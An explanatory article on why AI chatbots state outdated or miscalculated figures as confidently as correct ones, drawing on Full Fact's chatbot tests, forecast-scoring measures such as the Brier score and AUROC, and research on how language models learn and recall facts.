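# Why chatbots state wrong figures as confidently as right ones, and why readers cannot tell them apart

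## Correct and incorrect figures in one answer

People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude many of the questions they once took to a search engine or a reference book. Google claims 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the automatic summaries in its search results, according to *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, a project announcement by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. Many of the answers contain figures, meaning numbers stated as facts, such as counts, prices, rates, dates, measurements and percentages. Chatbots get many figures right and some wrong, and a wrong figure usually has as many digits and is worded as confidently as the correct figures around it.

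The project's first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, appeared in October 2026. The charity's staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic matters such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. For timeliness, the markers checked whether an answer was current and whether the chatbot acknowledged that it might be out of date. For transparency, they checked whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty and attributed its claims to good sources. They also scored factual accuracy, consistency from day to day, and what the charity calls civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

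The Turkish news outlet TRT Haber reported several of the results in detail. The five chatbots were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, and the test began in mid-July. One question was how many migrants had reached the United Kingdom in small boats in the first half of 2026. Most of the chatbots gave correct figures, but on 4 August Gemini answered 12,210. Full Fact's checkers worked out where that number came from. The reported total for the year stood at 14,526 on 1 August, and 2,316 people had arrived in July:

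14,526 − 2,316 = 12,210

The subtraction is correct, but the starting total runs to 1 August. Taking away July therefore leaves January to June plus one day of August, so the answer is too high by the number of people who landed on that day. July's arrivals averaged about 75 a day. A single day can differ a great deal from the average, but the error is probably small relative to the total, and the answer would still be useful as a rough estimate. But 12,210 looks like an exact count, and nobody could tell from the number alone that it is wrong.

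The error on asylum support was proportionally larger. Several chatbots gave the weekly payment as £8.86, which is 11% too low. The rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025, more than a year before the test began. Gemini and Claude presented the old rate as current in some of their answers. Because £8.86 was once correct, a reader who searched for it might well find genuine pages confirming it.

Other answers changed from day to day. Asked what year England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. This error is in a name rather than a figure, but the fault is the same as with the £8.86.

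Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the real problem was that chatbots used the same confident tone whether an answer was correct, out of date or about something that had not yet happened, TRT Haber reported. He also said answers were often incomplete, short of context or poorly sourced, though he did not accuse the models of generally spreading misinformation. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, responded that improving factual accuracy was a main focus and that its newer models continued to reduce errors.

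These failures were selected, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Full Fact described the overall picture as mixed. It found that the chatbots answered many questions reliably and accurately, and that none repeated the core falsehoods surrounding the more sensitive topics. The Open Data Institute, a British research body, compared responses to more than 22,000 prompts about public services with official government sources. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, it found many correct answers, but quality varied widely, especially on specialised or less common questions. Some of the models tested were small or already old. Mehmeti (2026), in *When chatbots become 'answer engines'*, describes a smaller study of 100 questions about Kosovo, the Western Balkans and contested territories elsewhere. Most answers from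 the three chatbots tested were broadly accurate, but some contained inaccuracies or inventions.

The consumer organisation Which? gave its highest overall accuracy score, 67%, to Gemini and its lowest, 58%, to ChatGPT and the search chatbot Perplexity. Sims reports in *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* that the BBC and 22 public media organisations found faults in about 45% of chatbot answers about news stories. That figure counts answers with a fault anywhere in them, and the most common fault was in the sourcing. An answer of ten sentences with one bad link counts as faulty even if every number in it is right. Most individual statements can therefore be true even when a high share of answers is faulty. This is difficult for readers, because most of a faulty answer is then worth believing.

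### How a chatbot comes to state a figure

A chatbot writes its answers using a language model, a very large mathematical function that developers adjust until it predicts well how passages of text continue. These passages, called training data, include web pages, books and articles. To answer a question, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which may be a whole word, part of a word or a few digits. The software selects one token, adds it to the answer and repeats the process. A long number usually takes several tokens, so "14,526" might be written as "14", then a comma, then "526".

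Prediction of this kind produces natural, convincing language, but it does not include checking the sentence against a reliable source, as Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident* points out. The result is sometimes a hallucination, a plausible false statement that a language model generates. When Which? testers asked for the best savings rates on the market, ChatGPT named a product that does not exist, and Microsoft's Copilot quoted inaccurate rates. Neither mistake looks odd on the page. By this definition, an outdated benefit rate presented as current is also a hallucination, though it has a very different origin from an invented savings account.

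A model's training data stops at a date called its cutoff. Early versions of ChatGPT had a cutoff of September 2021 and no access to the live internet, and Sims recalls that OpenAI once blamed outdated answers on this. Training data that stops in spring 2025 could include £8.86 many times and £9.95 not at all. Chatbots can now also search the web. The software sends out a query and gives the model text from the pages it finds to use in its answer. Answers based on a search can still be wrong. Gemini's incorrect answer about small boats almost certainly relied on one, since it appeared on 4 August and used a total for 1 August, too recent for any training data.

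How much the cutoff matters depends on whether the fact can change. The boiling point of water at sea level and the date of a past election are fixed, but benefit rates, populations and train fares change. The wording of a question can determine which kind of fact it asks for. The year England's women won a particular championship is fixed, but the year England *last* won a trophy changes with the next victory, so 2022 could be right at one time and wrong later.

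Chatbots often give correct and incorrect figures in the same answer. In the BBC study, as Sims reports, Copilot gave the correct date of Pope Francis's death but also described him as the current pope. Its mistake was about who is pope now, which changes over time, unlike a date of death. A reader could catch it because a dead man cannot be pope, but numbers rarely contradict each other so obviously.

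### The three parts of the problem

Suppose an answer about asylum gives 1951 as the year of the United Nations Refugee Convention and £8.86 as the weekly support rate in Britain. (The example is constructed, but both figures are real.) The answer states each exact figure in a short, flat sentence, with no source, qualifying word or indication of when the figure was current. The year will always be right, but the rate went out of date in June 2025.

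The problem arises only when some figures in an answer are wrong, the wrong figures are as precise as the right ones, and nothing in the text distinguishes them. If the wrong figures were rounded, as in "about £10", readers would have a reason to doubt them. If the text said "£8.86, as of 2024", readers would know to check that number again. Chatbots commonly remove these clues by giving every figure in an answer the same wording, precision and formatting, whatever its chance of being right. This pattern can be called uniform presentation, and it has exceptions, since chatbots sometimes add a date or a caveat.

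Neither a chatbot's disclaimer nor its fluency helps readers tell correct figures from incorrect ones. Most chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes, as Which? observed, but the notice applies equally to 1951 and £8.86 and gives no reason to check one before the other. Mehmeti points out that clear, authoritative text feels reliable, although neither quality guarantees that anyone has verified it.

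Citations sometimes help, but Full Fact found that the chatbots attributed claims to sources inconsistently. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reported in May 2026 that the start-up Forum AI had put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to four chatbots. According to Forum AI, the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so the finding needs independent confirmation. If it holds, polished answers need more checking than plain ones.

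Readers also cannot count on a chatbot to decline a question it cannot answer reliably. In the Open Data Institute's test, the chatbots attempted every question, including those they answered incompletely or wrongly, and rarely said that they did not know, according to Computer Weekly. The institute warns that misinformation about public services may have severe consequences for the person who asked, and that these are "likely invisible". Someone who plans around a payment figure that is too low may never learn that it was wrong. Researchers can measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy (calibration) and how well that confidence separates true claims from false ones (discrimination), but a reader cannot apply either measure to a text that states every figure with equal confidence.

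None of these answers should be called a lie. Lying means saying something you believe is false in order to deceive, and none of these cases requires that belief or purpose. Gemini's 12,210 is the correct difference between two reported counts, and £8.86 was the real rate until a new one replaced it. Readers who look for a motive won't find one, and the figures will still look sound to them.

An answer that is wrong throughout is easier to catch than one with a single error, because checking any one figure exposes it. If one figure in ten is wrong, a reader who checks one at random will find it correct nine times in ten. A reader who checks three will still miss the error seven times in ten (9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 = 7/10), and may then trust the remaining seven figures more than before. Some errors can also be noticed without looking anything up. Computer Weekly reports that one model in the Open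 Data Institute's test advised that a person raising a child whose parents have died can claim Guardian's Allowance only as the guardian of a child who has died. Anyone who reads that sentence slowly will see that something is wrong with it, but slow reading won't reveal that "£8.86" should be "£9.95".

Vague answers are more likely to be true but less useful. "About 12,000 people" would probably have been a true answer to the question about small boats, and the reader could have seen from the wording how far to rely on it. But a person who wants to know whether a payment is correct needs the rate to the penny. Making every figure vague is therefore not a remedy, because it would make the correct ones less useful too.

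A chatbot can also give an exact figure but omit the condition that made it true. Full Fact found that several models gave a single answer where the rules differ between the four nations of the United Kingdom, so a rule for one part appeared to apply everywhere. Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* records an older case. Researchers asked whether it was correct that the Labour Party's plans would save families up to £300 a year on energy bills from 2030, and ChatGPT repeated the claim instead of assessing it. The claim was misleading because the £300, though a genuine estimate, was out of date and came from a report that had not examined Labour's plans. That report estimated how much lower an average household's electricity bill would be in 2030 than in the summer and early autumn of 2023 if the country met a different set of commitments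 on cutting carbon emissions.

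## What the reader loses when every figure looks equally certain

Suppose a chatbot gives an answer containing 20 figures, 17 right and 3 wrong, and the developer adds a percentage after each figure to show how likely it is to be right. If every figure gets 85%, the labels are accurate, because 17 out of 20 is 85%, but they don't help a reader find the three errors.

### Calibration without discrimination

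The labels in this example are perfectly calibrated, because 85% of the figures marked 85% are right. (Calibration properly describes many claims, and the example uses one answer as typical of them.) But the labels have no discrimination, because a reader cannot use identical labels to tell right figures from wrong ones.

Uniform confidence can also mislead researchers who test language models. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can score well on this measure by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Its confidence then gives no information about which answers are likely to be wrong.

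A system can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who puts 100% confidence on every correct response and 99% on every incorrect one. The ratings separate right from wrong perfectly, but 99% is far too high for responses that are always wrong. Readers who believed the 99% would be misled until they noticed the pattern, which would let them find every error.

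Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in weather forecasting, explain that a statistical correction can in principle always bring forecast probabilities into line with actual outcomes, but cannot improve a forecast's ability to separate one situation from another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) makes a similar point about AI systems, where improving discrimination typically requires changing a model's design or training. Readers can do some of the recalibration themselves, since someone who learns that a chatbot's "99%" figures are usually wrong can start checking them. But if all 20 figures are labelled 85%, replacing 85% with a more accurate number still gives them all the same label, so readers cannot use it to tell which figures are more likely to be wrong.

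### The Brier score and its three parts

Weather forecasters worked on this problem decades before chatbots existed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a way to score forecasts such as "30% chance of rain". In the form most researchers now use, the Brier score is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

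Here p is the confidence in a figure, y is 1 if the figure is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the sum runs over all N figures. A perfect score is 0, and lower is better. (Brier's original formula also counted the gap for the opposite outcome, which doubles the result.) With 85% on every figure, the example scores

(17 × 0.15² + 3 × 0.85²) / 20 = 0.1275

Now suppose the developer flags five figures, including all three errors, by putting 40% on them and 100% on the other 15. Two of the five flagged figures are right, so 40% is accurate, and so is 100% for the rest. The labels are still perfectly calibrated, but the score improves to

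(2 × 0.60² + 3 × 0.40² + 15 × 0²) / 20 = 0.06

The meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to show where such an improvement comes from. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), he split the Brier score into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas. They require sorting the figures into groups that share the same confidence. In each group, n is the number of figures, P is the confidence and a is the proportion that are right, while ā is the proportion right in the whole answer:

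reliability = Σ (n/N) × (a − P)²

resolution = Σ (n/N) × (a − ā)²

uncertainty = ā × (1 − ā)

Reliability, despite its name, measures calibration error, so 0 is the best value. Resolution measures discrimination, and it grows as the accuracy of the groups moves away from the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the share of figures that are right, so for this answer it is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, whatever the labels.

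Reliability is 0 in both versions of the example. When every figure carries 85%, there is only one group, its accuracy is the overall accuracy, and resolution is also 0. With the flags, resolution is

(5/20) × (0.40 − 0.85)² + (15/20) × (1.00 − 0.85)² = 0.0675

and 0 − 0.0675 + 0.1275 gives the score of 0.06. All of the improvement comes from resolution. Siegert shows that resolution always has this meaning: it is how much the score improves when the correct rate for each group replaces a single average for everything.

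Another common measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Suppose you draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you would win, counting a tie as half a win, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. The table compares five ways of labelling the same 20 figures.

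| Labels | Brier score | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on every figure | 0.150 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 85% on every figure | 0.1275 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 40% on five figures that include all three errors, 100% on the rest | 0.060 | 0 | 0.0675 | 0.94 |
| 99% on those same five, 100% on the rest | 0.147 | 0.0870 | 0.0675 | 0.94 |
| 40% on five correct figures, 100% on the rest | 0.240 | 0.1200 | 0.0075 | 0.35 |

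Labelling the figures 99% or 100% gives a worse Brier score than labelling them all 85%, although a reader could use the 99% and 100% labels to find all three errors. Anyone who compared the two systems by Brier score alone would choose the one whose labels cannot help a reader find the errors. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) criticises machine-learning practitioners for routinely reporting the total score without separating its parts. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) separated the parts for two language models and found that their stated confidence had low resolution.

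Resolution can also mislead, because it measures how much the groups differ but not which group is better. In the last row, the developer has flagged five correct figures and left the errors unmarked. A reader who followed those flags would find no errors, yet resolution is slightly above zero. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which confidence is exactly backwards and resolution is as high as it can be. AUROC reveals the reversal by falling below 0.5.

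An ordinary chatbot answer states every figure flatly, which is closest to putting 100% confidence on each one. That approach is poorly calibrated and does not discriminate between right and wrong figures. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes a later remark by Murphy that ignoring uncertainty when communicating forecasts generally causes "the largest possible reduction in quality and value". One apparent exception in the table is that misplaced uncertainty flags are worse than none.

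*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls AUROC, a measure of discrimination, harder to interpret than a measure of calibration and less useful when a system goes into service. That is a fair point for a company that wants its software to reject any answer below, say, 90% confidence, because the rule works only if answers given 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. But a reader deciding which figure to look up first needs only to have the figures ranked from least to most reliable. Comparing systems by AUROC does require care. Servajean and Servajean explain that a model that is better at the task also has more information on which to base its confidence.

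### What five checks can find

Suppose the reader has time to check five figures. With the flags, those five checks find all three errors. Without them, one figure is as good a choice as another, and five random checks find an average of 5 × 3/20 = 0.75 errors. There are 15,504 ways to choose five figures from 20, and only 136 of them include all three errors, so the chance of finding all three is

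136 / 15,504 ≈ 0.9%

Suppose a chatbot's answer contains 20 figures, three of them wrong, and the reader can't tell which. If the reader checks five at random, the chance of finding none of the errors is about 40%. To have a better than even chance of catching all three, the reader would need to check 17. Random checks also don't make the unchecked figures more reliable, since on average 15% of them are still wrong.

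The flags save effort because they show the reader where checking is unnecessary. Similarly, Brier wrote that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities did not show how useful weather forecasts were, and that the most useful ones were generally those close to 0% or 100%. In his example, it rained on three of the ten occasions forecast. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would score best by giving a 30% chance of rain every time, but those forecasts would not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

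The flags in the example are better than a reader should expect in practice. Researchers measure real systems with a risk-coverage curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines coverage as the proportion of predictions left after a system rejects the least confident ones, and selective risk as the error rate among those left. In the 20-figure example, rejecting the five flagged figures leaves 75% coverage and a selective risk of zero, while rejecting five at random leaves the same coverage and an average selective risk of 15%.

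Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) calculated such a curve for Qwen3-14B, a small open model, in *SpanUQ*. They trained an add-on program to score the uncertainty of each statement in an answer, and compared its scores with human judgments of which statements were factually correct. Overall, 18.6% of the statements were wrong. Setting aside the most doubtful fifth reduced the error rate among the rest to 10.5%, whereas setting aside a random fifth left it at 18.6%. The most doubtful fifth therefore contained about 55% of the errors. If the same proportion held for the 20-figure answer, a reader who checked the four most doubtful figures would find 1.6 of the three errors on average, compared with 0.6 by chance.

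That estimate may be too generous for a single answer. The ranking pooled statements from many answers, so part of the gain could come from telling worse answers from better ones. Another method gave every statement in an answer the same score and still reduced the error rate to 16.1%, though such a score can't help a reader decide which statement in an answer to check first. The statements also included names and descriptions, not just figures.

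### Warnings that apply to every figure

A notice that "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to all 20 figures, but it can still improve calibration. If it lowers a reader's confidence in every figure from 100% to 85%, the Brier score falls from 0.15 to 0.1275, and the whole improvement comes from reliability. Resolution stays at 0, and a reader who checks five figures will still find 0.75 errors on average. If the notice lowers confidence in every figure to 60%, the score rises to 0.19, which is worse than with no notice.

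Hedging every figure has the same limitation. A reader who sees "I think" before all 20 figures can tell that the answer is doubtful, but has no more reason to check one figure than another. Hedges help the reader choose which figures to check only if some figures don't have them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that raising or lowering all of a model's confidence scores by the same amount doesn't change its AUROC, a measure of how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

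A single uncertainty score for a whole answer is another blanket warning, even when it is carefully measured. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence stating that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. She won her first in 1903. In their example, the whole sentence gets an uncertainty score of 0.52, which suggests a possible error but doesn't show where it is. Separate scores of 0.08 for "Polish physicist" and 0.81 for "1901" let the reader see that the date needs checking.

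Warnings about a particular kind of figure are more useful than general ones. In the answer about asylum, a note that benefit rates may have changed would lead a reader to check the £8.86 rather than the year of the Refugee Convention. Such a note doesn't require measuring the model's confidence, because it is based on which facts change over time. Experiments would be needed to show how well readers respond to marks on individual figures.

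### Trusting, checking or discarding everything

A reader who cannot tell right figures from wrong ones can trust them all, check them all or discard them all. The best choice depends on how long a check takes and how much trouble an error causes. Suppose 15% of the figures are wrong, every wrong figure would lose the reader the same amount of time, and a three-minute check always reveals the right figure. Trusting a figure would then lose the reader, on average, 15% of the time lost to an error, so checking is worthwhile only if an error would lose more than 3/0.15 = 20 minutes.

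When every figure looks equally certain, a reader has the same reason to check each one, so if one is worth checking, they all are. Checking half of them will, on average, do no better than checking all of them or checking none, whichever is better. If the chatbot flagged the figures it was less sure of, the reader could decide separately whether to check the flagged figures and the unflagged ones.

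| Trouble from one wrong figure | Best choice without flags | Expected cost | Best choice with flags | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | Trust all 20 | 9 minutes | Trust all 20 | 9 minutes |
| 10 minutes | Trust all 20 | 30 minutes | Check the 5 flagged | 15 minutes |
| 60 minutes | Check all 20 | 60 minutes | Check the 5 flagged | 15 minutes |

Trusting everything is reasonable when little depends on the answer, such as when a reader is just curious or wants a rough sense of scale, and the flags then add nothing. Checking everything makes sense for a benefits claim or a newspaper article, where one wrong figure could cause far more than an hour of trouble. A blanket warning can help here by persuading someone who would have trusted all 20 figures to check them. If each error causes 60 minutes of trouble, that change reduces the expected time lost from 180 minutes to 60.

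Discarding every figure is reasonable when checking is impossible or takes too long. At 85% accuracy, an unchecked figure is worth using only if a wrong one would do less than about six times as much harm as a correct one would do good (0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7). A train fare might meet that condition, but a drug dose usually would not. Discarding the whole answer loses 17 correct figures to avoid three wrong ones. With the flags, a reader could avoid the same three by discarding five figures, only two of them correct.

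In real answers, some errors matter more than others, and a reader short of time can start with the figures that would do the most damage if wrong. Someone planning a household budget would check the weekly payment before the year of a treaty. This is sensible even when the reader doesn't know which figure is more likely to be wrong, but it can waste checks on important figures that are correct. These calculations also assume that the reader knows the error rate. The reader of a single chatbot answer doesn't know whether it contains three errors or none, so even deciding whether to trust or check it involves some guesswork.

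### What readers can judge for themselves

Readers can use what they already know to choose which figures to check. Suppose a well-informed reader recognises ten of the 17 correct figures and is certain of them. All three errors are then among the other ten figures. If the reader checks five of those at random, they will find 1.5 errors on average, twice as many as before, and the chance of finding all three rises from 0.9% to 8.3%. In Murphy's terms, the reader's knowledge provides a resolution of 0.0225, a third of what the flags provided.

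But people mostly ask about things they don't know, so someone who has to ask for the weekly asylum payment can't correct a wrong answer from memory. What a reader does remember can also be out of date in the same way as the answer. Someone who remembers £8.86 from two years ago will take the chatbot's £8.86 as confirmation.

Readers who judge figures by plausibility are good at catching large errors. Most would question a weekly payment of £886, but not one of £8.86. Some wrong figures are convincing because they belong to a related fact. The first Nobel Prizes date from 1901, so a reader who half remembers the history may find 1901 more familiar than the correct year for Marie Curie's prize. Judging by plausibility can also lead readers to reject a true figure because it surprises them.

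A better test is to compare figures that should agree with each other. If the percentages in a breakdown add up to 112, at least one is wrong, though the total does not show which. But many figures in an answer are not arithmetically related, and those that are can share a mistake. For example, an answer could give the cost of support as £8.86 a week and £460.72 a year. These figures are consistent, but both are wrong, because the correct annual total is £517.40.

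Asking the chatbot again also tests only consistency. Zhang and colleagues trained their program on how often a model's repeated answers contradicted one another, and they acknowledge that this method cannot detect a confident error that the model repeats every time. A reader who asks twice and gets £8.86 both times still does not know whether the rate is current.

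## How a model recalls a figure, and why some come out wrong

A chatbot that answers without searching the web or running a calculation takes its figures from the language model's memory. This memory consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than a table that the software can consult. Together, the parameters determine the probability of each possible next token. During training, software repeatedly takes a passage of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. When a model completes "The weekly rate is £" with the right digits, it can do so because of many such adjustments.

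Developers train a model in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses most of the training data and produces a base model. In the second, post-training, developers turn the base model into a chatbot by training it further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers. Most of the facts a model can recall come from pretraining, so many wrong figures start there.

### Figures repeated often and figures seen once

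The speed of light, about 299,792 kilometres per second, appears in textbooks, encyclopedias and exercise sheets. Nearly all of them print the same digits, so training adjusts the model's parameters toward those digits thousands of times. If a figure appears only in the minutes of one council meeting, training adjusts the parameters toward it once, or a few times if the developer reuses the document, and training on other text can then weaken the effect.

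Many documents mention Einstein's birthday, so large models seldom get it wrong, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Other people's birthdays may appear only once, for example in an obituary. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong and none in the right season. They also asked three chatbots about his 2001 doctoral dissertation, which the chatbots dated to 2002, 2005 and 2007. All of these answers were in the right format, and the years were plausible for someone at his stage of career.

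A model learns an often-repeated figure equally well whether it is right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that base models can reproduce errors that are common in their training data.

Arithmetic provides some evidence that frequency matters for numbers in particular. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) cites work by Razeghi and colleagues on GPT-J 6B, an older model whose accuracy on arithmetic problems correlated with how often the terms appeared in its training data. But memory cannot account for everything that newer models do. Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, correctly adds seven two-digit numbers about half the time, although there are around 100 trillion such problems, far more than its training data could contain. A model can learn a procedure for addition, but it has to recall or guess a stranger's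 birthday because no procedure would produce it.

### Why 20% seen once implies about 20% wrong

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech formalized this as a theorem about base models. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The argument uses an estimation method that goes back to Alan Turing. The method counts the items that appear exactly once in a sample and divides by the sample's size to estimate the chance that the next item drawn will not already be in the sample. As a hypothetical example, if the training data contained 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of these were the only mention of that person's birthday, the next birthday statement would have about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday is not in the data.

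If people ask about birthdays in the same proportions, about a fifth of their questions concern a birthday that was never in the training data. No pattern connects names with dates, so a guess is right about one time in 365, and nearly all the answers to those questions are wrong. In this argument, the errors come from facts that the training data never mentioned. The facts mentioned once serve only to estimate how many were never mentioned, and a model may well recall some birthdays it encountered once.

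The theorem itself contains three corrections:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. The inequality holds with at least 99% probability.

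The middle terms matter when there are few examples. With a singleton rate of 20% and a million training examples, the guaranteed minimum is

0.20 − 0.005 − 0.118 − δ = 0.077 − δ

so the theorem guarantees an error rate of only about 8%, even if δ is zero. With 100 million examples, the minimum rises to 18%. The round figure of 20% is therefore what to expect from a very large body of text, and the strict guarantee is somewhat lower. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so for facts of this kind the estimate is close to the best that such a model can achieve.

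The result holds only under several assumptions. The correct answers must be random and independent of one another, so knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. Each fact must have a single written form, the training data must contain no errors, and the questions must come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues call the last assumption unrealistic, but expect real error rates to be even higher when it doesn't hold.

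The most important assumption is that δ is small. For all the statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability, δ is the difference between how often the model produces them and how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to reduce this difference, because if scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, further training would make that change. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would make no errors, but its output would no longer resemble the training text, so δ would be large and the guaranteed minimum error rate would no longer apply.

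Many figures people ask about are less arbitrary than birthdays. A benefit rate is usually close to the previous year's, and a town's population is somewhat related to the number of schools it has and the size of its council. A model can use such patterns to get near the right number. The theorem applies most naturally to details the patterns don't determine, such as the exact day of an event or the last digits of a count.

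The result also does not give a minimum error rate for a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Post-training can also make a model less well calibrated. The paper reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but the post-trained model's matched less well. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain after post-training largely to tests that reward guessing.

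Even for a base model, the theorem gives an average over many questions. It explains why some of the birthdays must be wrong but cannot be used to identify them, and a reader cannot find out how often a particular figure appeared in the training data.

### When the old value outnumbers the new one

Repetition nearly always helps a model recall a fixed fact, such as a boiling point, because pages from 1990 and 2025 give the same figure. But it can make the answer worse when the fact changes. Models learned the £8.86 asylum rate from pages published while it was current, and those pages stayed on the web after the rate rose to £9.95 in June 2025.

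Suppose, in another invented example, that the training data contain 900 pages with the old rate, £8.86, and 100 with the current one, £9.95, and that nothing else in the text helps to choose between them. A model that predicts this text well will give the old rate a probability of about 0.9, which matches its share of the pages. The chatbot will then give the old rate every time if the software always selects the most probable token, and about nine times in ten if it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

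Random selection of this kind might explain why several chatbots in Full Fact's test changed their answer about England's last football trophy from day to day. Their search results could also have varied, so the answers alone aren't enough to identify the cause. In real training data, a value's chance of being chosen also depends on more than the number of pages that give it, since many pages carry dates and a model can learn to connect a value with a year.

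A model's training data contain no values from after the cutoff, and little text about the most recent values before it. A model whose training data end in August 2025 has only two months of pages with the new rate, compared with all the pages from the period before. The newest value of a changing fact therefore often has the least text about it, even when it falls within the training period.

A model may give an outdated figure because the new one was missing from its training data or because the old one appeared there more often, and the two problems need different remedies. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to tell them apart. It represents a changing fact as a series of periods, each with its own correct answer, and classifies a model's answer by comparing the relevant period with the model's cutoff. Its 3,511 test queries cover 1,342 facts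 about who held a position at a given time. They include no rates or counts, but the method would work for those too. If a model with a cutoff of May 2025 answers £8.86, it is giving the value that was correct when its data ended, and only newer training or a web search could help. If a model with a cutoff in 2026 answers £8.86, the new rate was probably in its data but outnumbered by the old one.

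Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024), in *MuLan*, tested whether six language models process facts that can change, such as the president of a country, differently from facts that can't. They expected models to encode changeable facts in a way that makes them easier to update, and found consistent differences between the two kinds in the models' confidence, internal representations and response to updates. The models' internal workings therefore reflect, at least to some extent, whether a fact can change, but readers can't see this because the answers present both kinds of fact in the same way.

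A later paper, *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026), repeated this work alongside a second benchmark, DynamicQA, and confirmed that changeable facts are easier to update. In DynamicQA's measurements, models were less accurate on facts that change or that people dispute than on static ones. If both findings extend to figures, a chatbot's memory of a benefit rate deserves less trust than its memory of a treaty date, but the chatbot should replace the old rate relatively readily when given a current document.

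A model may give an outdated answer even when it has learned the new value. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark called evolveQA, which drew its questions from dated reports by Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the World Health Organization. Accuracy fell by between 6% and 31% on facts that had changed. Models often gave the old answer when they had to write their own, even though they chose the current one from a list. This is consistent with models having stored both values but being more likely to produce the older one in free text. But a list also makes the task easier, because it shows the model the current answer and rules out most of the alternatives. People usually ask chatbots open questions, so the poorer results on written answers are more relevant to ordinary use.

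A weakness of comparing changing facts with static ones is that the two groups can differ in other ways. For example, the changing facts may also be more obscure. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built from Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, addresses this by comparing administrative units that the reform altered with units it left unchanged. It concludes from a review of earlier research that language models still give outdated answers.

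### Writing the number one token at a time

Even when a figure appears in the training data and has not changed, the model still has to write it out in tokens, and models divide numbers into tokens in different ways. According to Levy and Geva, Llama 3 has a token for every whole number from 0 to 999, which they describe as the common choice for modern models, while Mistral 7B uses one token per digit. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, explains that developers have to choose a method before training starts, so it is hard to change in an existing model.

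Suppose that somebody asks for the population of a town and the answer is going to be 48,317. (The figure and the probabilities are invented.) The model first gives "48" a probability of 0.7, with most of the remainder on neighbours such as "47" and "49". The software selects "48" and adds a comma, which is practically certain. For the last three digits there are 1,000 possibilities, and the model spreads its probability over hundreds of them. The highest, "317", gets only 0.02, but the software has to select something and takes it. The probability of the whole number is

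0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014

or about one chance in 70. In the same answer the model might write the speed of light as 299,792 with a joint probability of 0.97. Both numbers appear on the screen as ordinary exact figures, and the probabilities do not appear at all.

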